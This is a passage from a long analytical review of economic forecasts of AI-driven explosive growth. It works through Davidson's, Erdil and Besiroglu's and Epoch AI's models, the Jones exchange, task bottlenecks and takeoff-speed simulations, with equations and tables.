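Suppose output, capital and research spending all grow at a rate *g*. Technology can then keep growing at *rg*, where *r* is the ratio *λ*/*φ*, so output grows at *rg* + *βg*. If *r* + *β* is more than one, output grows faster than the inputs. The extra output allows more investment, and growth accelerates.

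The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated *r* at about 0.32 for the United States, so growth accelerates if *β* is above 0.68. Today investment can't buy more people, and capital earns about 40% of income, which suggests that *β* is about 0.4 and *r* + *β* is only 0.72. If AI replaced human labour, copying every factory, machine and AI worker should double output. That would make *β* equal to 1 and *r* + *β* equal to 1.32, even if ideas were as hard to find as they are now.

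Automating research alone would not be enough for explosive growth in this model. If production still depends on a fixed number of people, *r* alone has to exceed one, and 0.32 is far below that. This matters for Cotra's later view that automating AI research could start the transition. Davidson answers that automated researchers could work on automating everything else. He also notes that returns to research are much higher in computing than in the economy as a whole. The estimates he cites correspond to an *r* of about 5 for computer hardware and nearly 7 for machine-learning software. The stock of AI systems could therefore grow explosively first and speed up other industries afterwards.

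The condition for acceleration also does not determine how soon growth reaches 30%. With *r* at 0.32 and both *β* and *λ* at 1, growth eventually rises roughly as the fourth root of output. An economy that started on this path with 3% growth would take about 120 years to reach 30%. Explosive growth soon after the capability date also requires AI workers to be cheap enough to multiply quickly.

Erdil and Besiroglu treat this as a separate argument, in a model where technology doesn't improve. They put the cost of an AI worker at $15,000, just low enough for 30% growth at a saving rate of 20%, by assuming that the human brain performs $10^{15}$ operations a second. If it performs $10^{16}$, the cost is $150,000 and explosive growth looks unlikely at 2023 hardware prices. Prices were halving about every two and a half years, so a tenfold fall would take a little over eight years. In this model,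 the later human-level AI arrives, the cheaper it is to run and the more likely it is to bring explosive growth straight away.

### How a slow task limits output

All this assumes that AI can do everything, or nearly everything, that workers do. Suppose instead that the economy consists of two equally important tasks and AI can do only one of them. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the amounts of each task. Total output is

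$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}x_1^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}x_2^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma}$$

The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of the other. If *σ* is below one, each task is essential. When *σ* is 0.5, *ρ* is −1.

| Amount of the automated task | Amount of the human task | Total output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
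| 2 | 1 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.82 |
| 100 | 1 | 1.98 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 2.00 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 4.00 |

Even unlimited output of the automated task only doubles total output. In the last row, everyone whose work AI has taken over moves to the other task, which doubles total output again.

Farming has gone through something similar. In 2018 one farmer in Illinois harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in twelve hours with a single machine. Agriculture used to be about half of the American economy and is now a couple of per cent, because food became cheap and people spent their money on other things. Further progress in farming therefore adds very little to total growth.

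A bottleneck of this kind limits how large output can get, but whether growth passes 30% a year depends on how quickly the gain arrives. A fourfold increase in output is enough for about five years of growth at 30% a year, but few people would call the growth explosive if the same increase took forty years.

If AI does all but a fraction *f* of tasks, its output on those tasks is effectively unlimited, and workers can move freely, then output rises by a factor of

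$$f^{(1-\rho)/\rho}$$

If a tenth of tasks remain unautomated and the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, output increases a hundredfold, enough for seventeen years of 30% annual growth. Erdil and Besiroglu base their choice of elasticity on estimates for the US economy that range from 0.45 to 0.87. But those estimates measure substitution between capital and labour as a whole, and may not apply well to substitution between automated work and the last few tasks that machines can't do.

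### Davidson's one in ten

Davidson concluded in 2021 that the probability of explosive growth by 2100 was more than 10%. He put the chance of developing sufficiently advanced AI in time at over 30%, and the chance of explosive growth if that happened at over one third. Multiplying the two lower limits gives 10%.

The capability estimate was low compared with others he cited. Keeping his one third fixed shows how much the result depends on it.

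| Estimate of the capability | Probability | Multiplied by one third |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson's earlier study of historical analogies, human-level AI by 2080 | 15% | 5% |
| Davidson's conclusion in 2021, by 2100 | Over 30% | Over 10% |
| Survey of AI researchers, full automation by 2080 | 30% or 60%, depending on the wording | 10% or 20% |
| Cotra, human-level AI by 2080 | 70% | 23% |
| Cotra, transformative AI by 2100 | 80% | 27% |

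Replacing 30% with Cotra's 80% raises the estimate from 10% to 27% with no change in the economic assumptions. Strictly, her 80% should be multiplied by more than one third, because her definition of transformative AI already includes the potential for fast growth.

Davidson's overall estimate of the probability of explosive growth by 2100 is "more than 10%", but the outline of his appendices puts it at about 30%. The two figures are compatible because the first is only a lower limit, so comparing a later forecast with "Davidson's 10%" wrongly treats that limit as a best guess.

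Erdil and Besiroglu report that Davidson tentatively gave explosive growth a 30% probability conditional on sufficiently advanced AI, but the conditional figure in his conclusion is over one third. His report gives 30% twice, once as the minimum chance of developing such AI and once as the overall chance of explosive growth, so Erdil and Besiroglu may have mistaken an unconditional figure for a conditional one. The numerical difference is small, but someone who multiplied the overall 30% by the chance of AI would count the uncertainty about AI twice.

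Davidson compared his figures with economists' opinions. In a 2018 survey on growth to 2100, no expert's 90th percentile for average annual growth in income per person was above 6%. He found this the most compelling evidence for ordinary growth, although the respondents rated their own expertise at only six out of ten and nobody had asked them about AI. They were also estimating an average over about eighty years, which a single year of 30% growth would raise by only about a third of a percentage point. A respondent could therefore have expected such a year without giving an unusually high answer.

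The economist William Nordhaus had looked for early signs of explosive growth in American data. Five of his seven tests suggested that it wasn't coming, and the other two pointed to about 2100. These results lowered Davidson's probability of explosive growth before 2040 but hardly changed it for 2050 to 2100. He expected broad economic statistics to give less warning than figures for the machine-learning industry.

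Davidson also built a forecast from past growth alone, without modeling AI explicitly. Roodman's model treats slow growth in recent decades as a temporary deviation and gives a median of 2043. Davidson let slow growth carry over from one period to the next and gave recent data more weight. His median was 2093, with a 15% chance that explosive growth never occurs. Almost all of the fifty-year difference comes from the two models' different assumptions about the same historical data.

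### The exchange with Benjamin Jones

The economist Benjamin Jones, who wrote a 2017 paper on AI and bottlenecks with Philippe Aghion and Charles Jones, reviewed Davidson's report. He declined to give a probability but called 30% growth "very unlikely".

Jones first objected to the historical precedent. Davidson had argued that growth rose tenfold in the past, from 0.3% to 3%, so another tenfold rise, to 30%, is conceivable. Jones replied that the ratio depends on an ancient growth rate that nobody knows. If growth was once 0.03%, it has risen a hundredfold, and the same reasoning would allow 300% next. History reliably shows only an increase of about three percentage points. Davidson partly agreed, but answered that an economist in 1600 could have used the same argument to rule out growth of 3%. His answer is a good reason not to dismiss 30%, but it does little to show that 30% is likely.

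Jones also noted that an economy growing this fast, doubling every two and a half years, would be about a thousand times richer after twenty-five years. The United States today is only about a hundred times richer per person than the level at which people starve. In Jones's view, producing the new wealth would require new kinds of equipment, and the owners of the old equipment and the workers trained to use it would try to stop the change. Pilots and airlines, for example, would oppose a technology that made aircraft worthless.

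Davidson suggested a route to very fast growth that needs fewer inventions. If average world income is $10,000 a year and some people spend $1 million, giving everyone the life of the very rich would raise output a hundredfold using kinds of goods that already exist. Doing this over eighteen years would require growth of about 30% a year. Jones objected that he had been picturing 30% growth in the United States, at the frontier of technology. He thought poor countries mostly stay poor because of corruption, conflict and weak property rights, and he saw no account of how AI would fix those problems. Davidson replied that differences in skill also explain part of the gap between rich and poor countries, and that AI could supply skill directly.

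The estimates differed most in their assumptions about bottlenecks. Jones argued that computers have improved by more than 30% a year for decades while overall growth has, if anything, slowed. Self-driving cars would replace drivers, but adding more of them wouldn't get anyone across town faster and might make the traffic worse. Research has bottlenecks too. An AI that needed a larger particle collider to test its theories would have to wait for people to build one.

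Jones and Davidson each worked out what would happen if AI became infinitely productive at half of all tasks. Jones said that income per person would rise by only 50%. Davidson, using an elasticity of substitution of two thirds, found that output would quadruple. In the formula for two equal tasks, with nobody changing jobs, Jones's figure requires an elasticity of about 0.37. If workers can move freely to the remaining tasks, output at least doubles whatever the elasticity, so his figure also requires most displaced workers to stay where they are or find nothing useful to do. The two estimates therefore differ because of the elasticity chosen and the assumption about whether workers can move, and economists can try to measure at least the elasticity.

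Jones conceded that growth of 30 per cent a year was more plausible for a limited period, such as a decade, than for a century. A century of it would make people 250 billion times richer, which he considered practically the same as infinity. His strongest objections are to sustained growth, so someone could accept all of them and still give a fair chance to a single year of growth at that rate, which is what forecasters usually ask about.

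### Twelve arguments and their weights

Erdil and Besiroglu reviewed the debate more systematically, covering three arguments for explosive growth and nine against. They considered the feedback between ideas and output moderately strong evidence for it. They didn't fully endorse the calculation about cheap AI workers, because it leaves out robots and any rise in the price of chips, but they still thought it made explosive growth fairly plausible. They had the least confidence in the third argument, that partial automation could bring a large one-off gain in a short time, because nobody knows what fraction of tasks would remain unautomated or how long the gain would take.

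For the objections they used verbal ratings, which correspond to ranges of probability.

| Objection | Main reply | Chance that it prevents explosive growth |
|---|---|---|
| Governments restrict AI | Restrictions would have to be worldwide and last for decades | 10–33% |
| Land, energy or capital runs short | There is room for output to grow at least a hundredfold | 10–33% |
| Automation is slow | The last tasks to go bring the largest gains | 10–33% |
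| AI is too unreliable to deploy widely | People would have to keep a large share of tasks | 10–33% |
| Statistics miss the growth | Agencies would adapt to a faster economy | 10–33% |
| Research gets too hard | Growth in the number of AI workers may be enough | 1–10% |
| People prefer human services | Such services are probably a small share of the economy | 1–10% |
| Earlier technologies didn't speed up growth | None of them made labour accumulable | 1–10% |
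| Physics sets limits | The limits are still far away | 1–10% |

They compared regulating AI to regulating nuclear weapons rather than nuclear power, because the military and economic rewards would tempt countries to abandon shared restrictions. Their historical example is England, which banned the export of textile machinery and the emigration of skilled workers during the Industrial Revolution. Smugglers got both out, and the government had given up by the 1840s. This shows how hard it is to keep a technology inside one country, but it is weaker evidence about whether many governments could restrict a technology they all feared.

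Their conclusion about slow automation depends on timing. In their example, a ten-thousandfold rise in output over eighty years averages only 12% growth a year. The same rise would have to take no more than 35 years to average 30%. They consider thirty to forty years the slowest plausible transition, so steady growth could fall on either side of 30%. But growth need not be steady. If machines take over essential tasks at a constant rate, most of the growth comes near the end, when the last bottlenecks disappear, so growth can exceed 30% in the final years even if the average doesn't.

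The same point explains an apparent inconsistency. When discussing unreliable AI, they say that leaving a quarter of tasks to people, with an elasticity of substitution of one third, could plausibly block explosive growth. When discussing human preferences, they use the same two numbers and find that output would rise roughly tenfold, which would be enough for explosive growth if it happened in under a decade. The exact increase is eightfold, which takes about eight years at 30% annual growth. Whether the bottleneck blocks explosive growth therefore depends on how fast the transition happens, which neither number measures.

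They concluded that if AI can do nearly everything people do, explosive growth this century is "about as likely as not", which means 33 to 66% on their scale. They thought any probability below 20% was unreasonably low.

The estimate of one in two depends on how correlated the nine objections are, as well as on their ratings. If the objections were independent, the chance that none of them prevented explosive growth would be between 9% and 57%, or 24% using the middle of each rating's range. At the other extreme, if the weaker objections held only when the strongest one did, the chance would be between 67% and 90%. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that the objections are correlated. For example, if intelligence turns out to be very useful, it will help people around several obstacles at once, and several objections rely on the same low elasticity. That is reasonable, but much of the difference between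 24% and one in two then comes from a judgement about correlation that they don't quantify.

They also wrote that the odds of widespread automation and explosive growth both occurring by 2100 were about even. This is close to their conditional estimate, so the two are consistent only if the capability is almost certain to arrive this century or if both estimates are very approximate. For instance, a conditional chance of 60% and an 85% chance of the capability arriving would give 51%.

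Between 2021 and 2023, the published conditional estimate went from "over one third" to "about as likely as not". The two figures came from different people and may be compatible, since the first is a lower limit of one third and the second is a range that starts there. Both reports use the research productivity estimates by Bloom and colleagues, so new data on research productivity can't explain the more confident wording. The 2023 review adds a calculation of what AI workers would cost and treats partial automation more explicitly. Davidson, and later Epoch AI, went on to simulate the transition year by year.

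### Weak links and the speed of automation

Economists returned to bottlenecks in 2026, now often called "weak links", meaning essential tasks that machines can't do well. According to *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti found that automation brings explosive growth only if every weak link disappears. The paper identifies checking the AI's work as the final weak link. It argues that even if AI does 99% of the work, the 1% that is essential human oversight prevents a singularity, meaning growth that accelerates without limit.

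A year of 30% growth, the event forecasters are asked about, requires much less than a singularity. If 1% of tasks are not automated, the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5 and workers can move freely, output can rise ten-thousandfold before the remaining tasks stop it. Even if tasks can't substitute for one another at all, moving everyone into oversight raises output a hundredfold. These gains are enough for 35 and 17 years of 30% growth, respectively. They would be much smaller if few people could check the AI's work, which seems quite likely for advanced science. But a permanent weak link does not by itself rule out a year of 30% growth. A result that rules out unlimited growth should lower the probability of such a year, given human-level AI, only to the extent that it also makes a fast burst less likely.

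Davidson and colleagues reached a more favourable result in the same year. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes their model as one in which a singularity is possible despite bottlenecks, provided automation advances fast enough. The table shows how this can happen, using an elasticity of 0.5 and the same assumptions as before. It compares an example from Davidson's 2021 report, in which the share of tasks automated rises from zero to 50%, 80% and then 95%, with an economy that automates half of its remaining tasks at each step.

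| Step | Tasks left, steady automation | Output | Tasks left, accelerating automation | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| 1 | 50% | 4 | 50% | 4 |
| 2 | 25% | 16 | 20% | 25 |
| 3 | 12.5% | 64 | 5% | 400 |

In the steady case, output quadruples at every step, so growth is fast but constant. In the accelerating case, output rises fourfold, then about sixfold, then sixteenfold. People still have essential work at every step, but growth speeds up because no task remains a bottleneck for long. This is compatible with Charles Jones and Tonetti's result, since every weak link eventually disappears. The dispute is about whether some weak links are permanent and how quickly the others disappear.

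*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) makes the pace of automation depend on the data that machines accumulate as they work, whereas older models often fix it in advance. As machines get better at tasks they already do, those tasks become cheap and capital's share of income falls, as farming's share did. As machines take over new tasks, capital's share rises. When tasks are complements or only weak substitutes, the second effect is larger in this model, so capital's share grows. That share roughly corresponds to *β*, which has to rise from about 0.4 to above 0.68 before growth accelerates. The result is a reason to expect *β* to rise, but it doesn't establish that *β* will pass 0.68 or how long that would take.

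Simulations depend on similar choices. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of automation, uses a single fixed number to represent how well AI and human labour substitute for each other. *GATE* acknowledges that the real relationship is probably more complex and will change over time.

Economists' low estimates of AI's near-term effect are a different kind of evidence from the estimates above. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* reports that Daron Acemoglu put the total productivity gain over ten years at no more than 0.66%, and probably less than 0.53%. He was estimating the effect of AI that automates a limited set of tasks, many of them easy to learn. If he is right, the capability date may be far off, or the lag may be long. His figure is weak evidence about the conditional growth probability, because that probability applies only once AI can do the hard tasks.

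Estimating that probability better would require data on the tasks themselves. In his review, Benjamin Jones proposed starting by identifying which consumer goods and services, and which research activities, are essential and hardest to automate. Economists have so far had to guess *f*, the fraction of work left to people, and this would give them a basis for choosing it.

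## Tom Davidson's 2023 model of automation and growth

Cotra's calculation ends when a transformative system becomes affordable to train, and Davidson's 2021 report begins once human-level AI exists. Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) joined the two in one simulation, the Full Takeoff Model, which computes AI progress, automation, investment and world output together. In the model, AI that can do a fifth of the world's mental work already makes the economy richer and research faster, so AI that can do the rest arrives sooner.

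Researchers at Epoch AI coded the model and ran the simulations. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* presents the online version, where anyone can change the inputs.

Davidson measures AI by the share of cognitive tasks it could take over. A cognitive task is anything a person does with their brain or could do remotely, which includes a plumber deciding how to fix a leak but not turning the wrench. He weights each task by what people earned doing it in 2020. AI can "readily automate" a task if firms would profit from switching to AI and could do so within a year, and if there are enough chips to replace everyone who does the task now. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* refers to AI that can do 20% of jobs, but 20% of tasks could also mean a fifth of every job, with no job disappearing.

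Like Cotra's definition, these milestones describe what people could do with AI, whether or not they do it. The first milestone Davidson tracks is AI that could perform 20% of tasks. World output is about $100 trillion a year and workers receive roughly half of it, so automating a fifth of their work would be worth about $10 trillion a year.

### One year of the simulation

The simulation advances in steps, which are easiest to think of as years. Each year starts with a stock of people, machines, chips and technology. According to *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, three equations turn these into goods and services, hardware research and software research. Each equation combines capital, human labour and effective compute.

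Some of the year's investment buys chips and some pays for research, and both affect the effective compute in the largest training run. Effective compute is the product of spending, FLOP per dollar and algorithmic efficiency, as in Cotra's model. Cotra had each factor follow a trend, but Davidson makes FLOP per dollar and algorithmic efficiency depend on research. Each doubling of cumulative hardware research produces about five doublings of FLOP per dollar, and each doubling of cumulative software research produces about 1.25 doublings of algorithmic efficiency.

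Suppose that in one year the stock of hardware research grows by 8%, the stock of software research by 25% and the budget for the largest training run by 26%. A dollar then buys $1.08^5 = 1.47$ times as much computation, and algorithms become $1.25^{1.25} = 1.32$ times as efficient. Effective compute grows by a factor of 1.26 × 1.47 × 1.32, or about 2.4.

In Davidson's model, AI can do more tasks as effective compute grows. By default, a training run of $10^{32}$ FLOP with 2020 algorithms produces AI that can do 20% of tasks, and a run of $10^{36}$ FLOP produces AI that can do all of them. Davidson interpolates between these points.

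As in the growth models, people then move to the tasks that remain. If AI does a fraction *x* of tasks, output rises by a factor between 1/(1 − *x*) and 1/(1 − *x*)³, depending on how many AI workers there are. Automating half of all tasks multiplies output by between two and eight. The same formula applies to research, so AI that does half of the research tasks at least doubles research effort.

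Both effects carry over into the next year. A richer world can spend more on training, and a larger research effort adds more to the stocks of research. If automation doubled research effort in the example above, the stocks would grow by 16% and 50% instead of 8% and 25%. Effective compute would then grow 4.4-fold in a year instead of 2.4-fold, even if the training budget stayed the same.

The need for physical equipment slows this down. In Davidson's model, some tasks require machines and buildings, which neither people nor AI can replace. His "wild guess" is that unlimited AI workers with no extra equipment would raise world output about sixfold and hardware research a hundredfold. The chips needed for experiments limit software research in the same way.

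In the model, AI speeds up research on chips and algorithms, but technology in the rest of the economy improves at a fixed rate. The feedback loop from output to ideas and back to output, which drives the long-run growth models, therefore operates only inside the computing industry. The simulation's rapid growth comes from automation and from accumulating chips and equipment, not from AI inventing better medicines or materials.

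### The inputs

| Input | Default | Range or alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Training requirement for all cognitive tasks, with 2020 algorithms | $10^{36}$ FLOP | Wide distribution; alternative version with a median of about $10^{31}$ |
| Gap in effective compute between 20% and 100% of tasks | 10,000-fold | 10-fold to 100 million-fold |
| Doublings of FLOP per dollar for each doubling of hardware research | 5 | |
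| Doublings of algorithmic efficiency for each doubling of software research | 1.25 | About 1 to 2 across his adjusted data series |
| Substitution between tasks, *ρ* | −0.5 (an elasticity of two thirds) | |
| Share of tasks at which investors "wake up" to AI | 6% | |

Davidson set the training requirement at $10^{36}$ FLOP, ten times Cotra's median of $10^{35}$. He raised it because AI that can do every cognitive task is harder to build than AI that could speed growth up tenfold, so part of the increase comes from a change in definition.

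He had little evidence for the size of the gap, which the *Takeoff speeds report*, his fuller account, ranks second only to the training requirement for importance and uncertainty. GPT-3 took about 300 times as much computation to train as GPT-2. Having tried both, he guessed that two more improvements of that size might take AI from 20% of tasks to all of them, which implies a gap of nearly 100,000-fold. Human brains suggested a smaller gap. A 10% larger brain is associated with about five more IQ points, so a brain ten times larger might gain 120 points if the relationship held that far. Training a network ten times larger on ten times as much data takes only a hundred times as much computation. He chose a gap between these two estimates.

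Davidson's estimate of the returns to software research is also based on weak data. He kept Cotra's slow rate of algorithmic progress, although most measurements suggested that efficiency doubled every one or two years. He warned that a faster rate would bring full automation two to five years closer. His resulting estimate of the returns was 1.25, which corresponds to the ratio *r* in the growth models. This is far below the estimate he cited in 2021, but still high enough for automated software research to keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. He put the probability of such a software-only acceleration at about 65% and expected it to make software 100 to 1,000 times more efficient before it ended.

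Davidson's model assumes a "wake-up" in investment once AI could automate 6% of tasks, worth about $3 trillion a year, rather than modelling why anyone invests. After that, the people and equipment devoted to hardware research grow by 17% a year instead of 4%. Worldwide spending on AI chips doubles about every three years, and the largest training run quickly takes up a bigger share of the chips.

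### Dates and the path of world output

In the model, with every input at its default, AI can readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks in 2039 and all of them in 2044.

Davidson's Monte Carlo analysis replaces the default inputs with random draws from a range. Epoch AI ran 10,000 simulations, each with its own draw, and discarded any draws that implied AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research. Within a draw, fast growth in one kind of AI spending usually came with fast growth in the others.

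| Percentile | All tasks, default requirements | All tasks, lower requirements | Years from 20% to 100%, default | Years from 20% to 100%, lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 2029 | 2027 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 20th | 2032 | 2028 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| 50th | 2043 | 2033 | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| 80th | 2070 | 2044 | 7.6 | 3.9 |
| 90th | 2100 or later | 2054 | 12.5 | 6.1 |

The median transition takes three years rather than five, partly because discarding implausible draws shrank the typical gap from 10,000-fold to about 2,000-fold. In many runs, AI research is also easier to automate than the rest of the economy, so research has already sped up by the time AI can do 20% of all tasks. The model's documentation gives slightly different medians, 2045 and 3.6 years, so a difference of a year or two between this model and another means little.

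The simulation also projects gross world product. Davidson reports its median doubling times at several points before full automation, and these times convert to annual growth rates.

| Years before AI can automate all tasks | GWP doubling time in years | Annual growth |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21.1 | 3.3% |
| 5 | 8.4 | 8.6% |
| 2 | 2.4 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.7 | 169% |

By interpolation between the rows, growth passes 30% a little more than two years before full automation, or around 2041 if full automation comes at the median date of 2043. Growth passes 5% about eight years before full automation, so in the simulation faster growth gives some warning. These dates are approximate because Davidson took the median of each quantity separately, and the median growth path may not match any single run.

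In this model, explosive growth comes before full automation (AGI), so the lag between capability and growth is negative if the capability date means full automation. Measured from the date when AI could automate 20% of tasks, the lag is positive but probably less than a year.

The simulation also has no delay between developing AI and using it, which Davidson notes strongly suggests that its growth rates are too high. In a separate Alignment Forum post, he guessed that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of tasks to being able to do all of them, but that people would take about ten years to go from using it for 20% of tasks to using it for more than 95%. He held this view weakly, and only for AI that people can control, because superhuman AI might remove the obstacles to its use.

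Growth may not be explosive if AI's effect on output is spread over ten years. Davidson guesses that unlimited AI workers, with no extra equipment, would raise output sixfold. That means growth of 82% a year if the rise takes three years, but only 20% a year if it takes ten. The economy would also accumulate equipment and improve its technology during that decade, so growth of 30% a year remains possible. But it would no longer follow almost automatically from the AI capability, as it does in the simulation.

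2041 is therefore not Davidson's forecast for when growth will reach 30%, and comparing it with his 2021 estimate would exaggerate how much he changed his view. In the 2023 simulations, AI can do all cognitive work by 2100 in 80 to 90% of cases, compared with the "over 30%" he gave for sufficiently advanced AI in 2021. The model's equations then take growth past 30% on the usual path. Most of the rise in the capability estimate comes from using Cotra's training requirements. The near-certainty about growth comes from a model without regulation or delays, and Davidson never offered it as a probability.

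### Feedback compared with fixed trends

Davidson ran his model beside Cotra's, in which spending and efficiency follow fixed trends, for three different training requirements.

| Training requirement | Gap | Fixed trends | With feedback | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{33}$ FLOP | 1,000-fold | 2043 | 2038 | 5 years |
| $10^{36}$ FLOP | 10,000-fold | 2050 | 2044 | 6 years |
| $10^{39}$ FLOP | Million-fold | 2062 | 2050 | 12 years |

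Davidson's table gives the last difference as eight years, but the dates beside it are twelve years apart, so at least one of those figures must be wrong. The middle row is more reliable. Davidson attributes about six years to AI that speeds up research and enlarges the economy before it can do everything, and about two years to larger training budgets. Other changes delay the date by about two years, which leaves a net difference of six.

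Help from AI affects the interval more than the date. In the simulation, automation takes about twelve years to go from 20% of tasks to all of them without this help, and five years with it.

In the first two rows, replacing fixed trends with feedback and lowering the requirement from $10^{36}$ to $10^{33}$ brings the date forward by twelve years, from 2050 to 2038. When the requirement is lowered first, that change accounts for seven years and feedback for five. When feedback is added first, each accounts for six. Averaged over both orders, the capability assumption (a thousandfold lower requirement) accounts for 6.5 years, and the economic assumption (feedback and the accompanying changes in spending) accounts for 5.5.

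This split is approximate. Davidson's date is for AI that can do every cognitive task, a stricter standard than Cotra's transformative AI, so the table understates the effect of his economic assumptions. The gap also shrinks from the second row to the first, which weakens the feedback.

When Davidson uses whole distributions instead of single values, his model gives a median of 2043 and Cotra's gives 2053. Lowering the median requirement by a factor of 100,000, to about $10^{31}$ FLOP, then moves his date to 2033. The new model and the lower requirement therefore each bring the date forward by about ten years.

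Some of the first ten years come from an assumption about how AI works, rather than from economic feedback. The Monte Carlo runs also let developers make up for a smaller training run by giving the trained AI longer to think. OpenAI had found that generating a hundred answers to a mathematics problem and picking the best helped as much as making the network thirty times larger. In the default scenario, by the time anyone could train a human-level AI, the world would have enough chips to run about ten trillion copies of it, leaving plenty of computation for longer thinking. Allowing this substitution brings the default date forward by about five years.

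### Which inputs matter most

To test the inputs, Epoch AI moved each one from a cautious value to an aggressive value while keeping the others at their defaults. Davidson ranked them by how much they changed the time from 20% to 100% of tasks:

1. the training requirement
2. the gap in effective compute
3. how much research slows down per person when more people work on it at once
4. returns to software research
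5. how much easier AI research is to automate than other work
6. how tightly the remaining human tasks limit research
7. how far extra thinking time can replace training

This ranking is for the length of the transition, and the ranking for the date of full automation may differ. A wider gap makes the transition longer but full automation earlier, because useful AI arrives sooner and has more time to speed up research. For example, if AI that can do everything needs $10^{36}$ FLOP, AI that can do 20% of tasks needs $10^{32}$ with a 10,000-fold gap but only $10^{30}$ with a million-fold gap. Davidson found that narrowing the gap enough to shorten the transition by two years delays full automation by about three.

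A lower training requirement, by contrast, brings the date forward. It also shortens the transition, because it leaves less room for a wide gap and because the largest training run uses only a small share of the world's chips when AI first becomes valuable, so developers can raise that share quickly.

An early reader, whose comments were published as *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, pointed out that when inputs are tested one at a time, an input may look unimportant only because the others are set to their defaults. The reviewer wanted Davidson to average each input's effect over all values of the others and to test inputs in pairs. This matters because the model multiplies many of its quantities together. For example, faster software research has a larger effect when AI can do most of it.

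### Criticism and Davidson's replies

The same reviewer thought the work was close to the best one could do with this method, but compared it to forecasting the Industrial Revolution in 1750 without knowing about electricity or aircraft. Trent Kannegieter was more sceptical of the dates and, with Davidson's encouragement, published five arguments for later medians.

The reviewer's most serious objection was to Davidson's estimate of the gap. The amount of computation needed to take an AI from beginner to champion at Go is little guide to how much harder the hardest paid work is than the easiest. Evidence from IQ also treats intelligence as a single scale, when AI can be brilliant at one task and useless at another. At best, such evidence sets a minimum for the gap. Davidson had averaged several of these figures, but if each is a minimum, he should have used the largest.

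Davidson agreed in part. He called the evidence weak and wrote that comparisons with animals and human brains ignore AI's uneven strengths, but he kept his central estimate at 10,000-fold. The reviewer's argument about minimums seems right, and it points to a wider gap. In this model, a wider gap would make the transition slower but bring full automation earlier.

One of the reviewer's technical objections has held up well. The simulation multiplies hardware by software, so a better algorithm gives the same proportional gain at every scale. The reviewer cited measurements in which the advantage of transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, over their predecessors grew with the size of the training run. If that trend were extrapolated from $10^{24}$ to $10^{36}$ FLOP, the gain from that one invention would be about 150 times larger than a small-scale test suggests. Three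 such inventions would add a factor of several million.

The chess data that Davidson examined also fit the reviewer's account. The 2021 program Stockfish could match a 1998 program with 100 times less computation at the scale of the 1990s, and with about 500 times less at a scale a hundred times larger. Davidson considered the data ambiguous because the gap in playing strength was slightly smaller at the larger scale. But his model measures efficiency by computation saved, and by that measure Stockfish's advantage grew. Epoch AI's later finding that algorithms improved much faster than Cotra assumed fits the reviewer's account as well.

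The reviewer argued that growth cannot accelerate without limit if every advance takes a minimum time to put to use. Davidson replied that delays should be short in AI research and chip production, where they matter most for AI progress, because those activities face less regulation and no wary customers. This is a reasonable defence of his dates for automation, but it does little to support his GWP path, which also depends on hospitals, builders and farms adopting AI.

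Davidson himself raised another difficulty. AI took decades to go from amateur level to beating champions at chess, Go and draughts, whereas his simulation has it surpass professionals at most paid work in a few years. To explain the difference, he suggested that investment in game-playing AI grew more slowly, that AI didn't help with the research, and that people skilled enough to be paid for their work vary much less in ability than game players do. He still thought the conflict needed investigation.

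Davidson adjusted his probabilities to account for some of what the model leaves out. He added about ten percentage points to the chance of a transition lasting under a year, mostly because capability might jump suddenly. He also lengthened the typical transition by around 30%, to account for delays in using AI for research and for the labour of collecting data. His final median for the length of the transition was still three years, with a 10% chance of more than twenty.

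Davidson's treatment of investment remained crude. He did not model how firms decide whether a training run would pay for itself, and he called his substitute, the "wake-up", a hack. Epoch AI's later GATE model included the choice of how much to invest.

### Later revisions

In 2023, Davidson thought AGI was unlikely by 2030 and would probably not arrive until after 2035. Building the model had raised his probability of AGI by 2060, because he reasoned that if AI good enough to speed up the remaining research were built before about 2040, AGI would follow by 2060. He also gave less weight than before to economists' worry that the last 10% of tasks would hold everything back. He thought AI able to do the other 90% would attract so much money, and do so much research, that the last tasks would soon be automated too.

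John Crox obtained the date of 2030 from Davidson's model with Epoch AI's figures by making two changes. Crox assumed faster growth in computation and algorithmic efficiency, in line with the trend since 2020, and lowered the training requirement to $2 \times 10^{32}$ FLOP, about one five-thousandth of the default. Crox derived this requirement from an estimate that AI systems of late 2024 could already automate 2.5% of AI research tasks.

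The online version originally gave about 2040. Faster trends alone moved that to late 2034, the lower requirement alone moved it to 2032, and together they moved it to late 2028. (The figure of 2030 is an average over more and less cautious scenarios.) Averaged over the two orders in which the changes can be applied, the faster trends account for about four years of the shift and the lower requirement for about seven.

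Neither change affected the assumptions about how automation raises output, so the revision came from the AI side of the model. The larger part of the revision is less certain because it depends on a share of research tasks that nobody had measured directly, and Crox considered anything from 1 to 10% plausible. The smaller part depends on growth in computation, which researchers can measure.

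## Epoch's GATE model and its successors

In Davidson's simulation, investment in AI speeds up on a fixed schedule once AI can do 6% of tasks. Epoch AI's March 2025 model, *GATE* (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous), instead calculates how much the world ought to spend on AI, given what AI would earn. As in Davidson's model, the output that AI adds pays for more computation.

One imaginary decision-maker, whom economists call a social planner, makes every choice. Each year the planner divides world output between consumption, ordinary capital, chips, and research on hardware and software, and divides computation between training new AI and running existing AI. The planner's goal is to maximise the lifetime welfare of a typical household:

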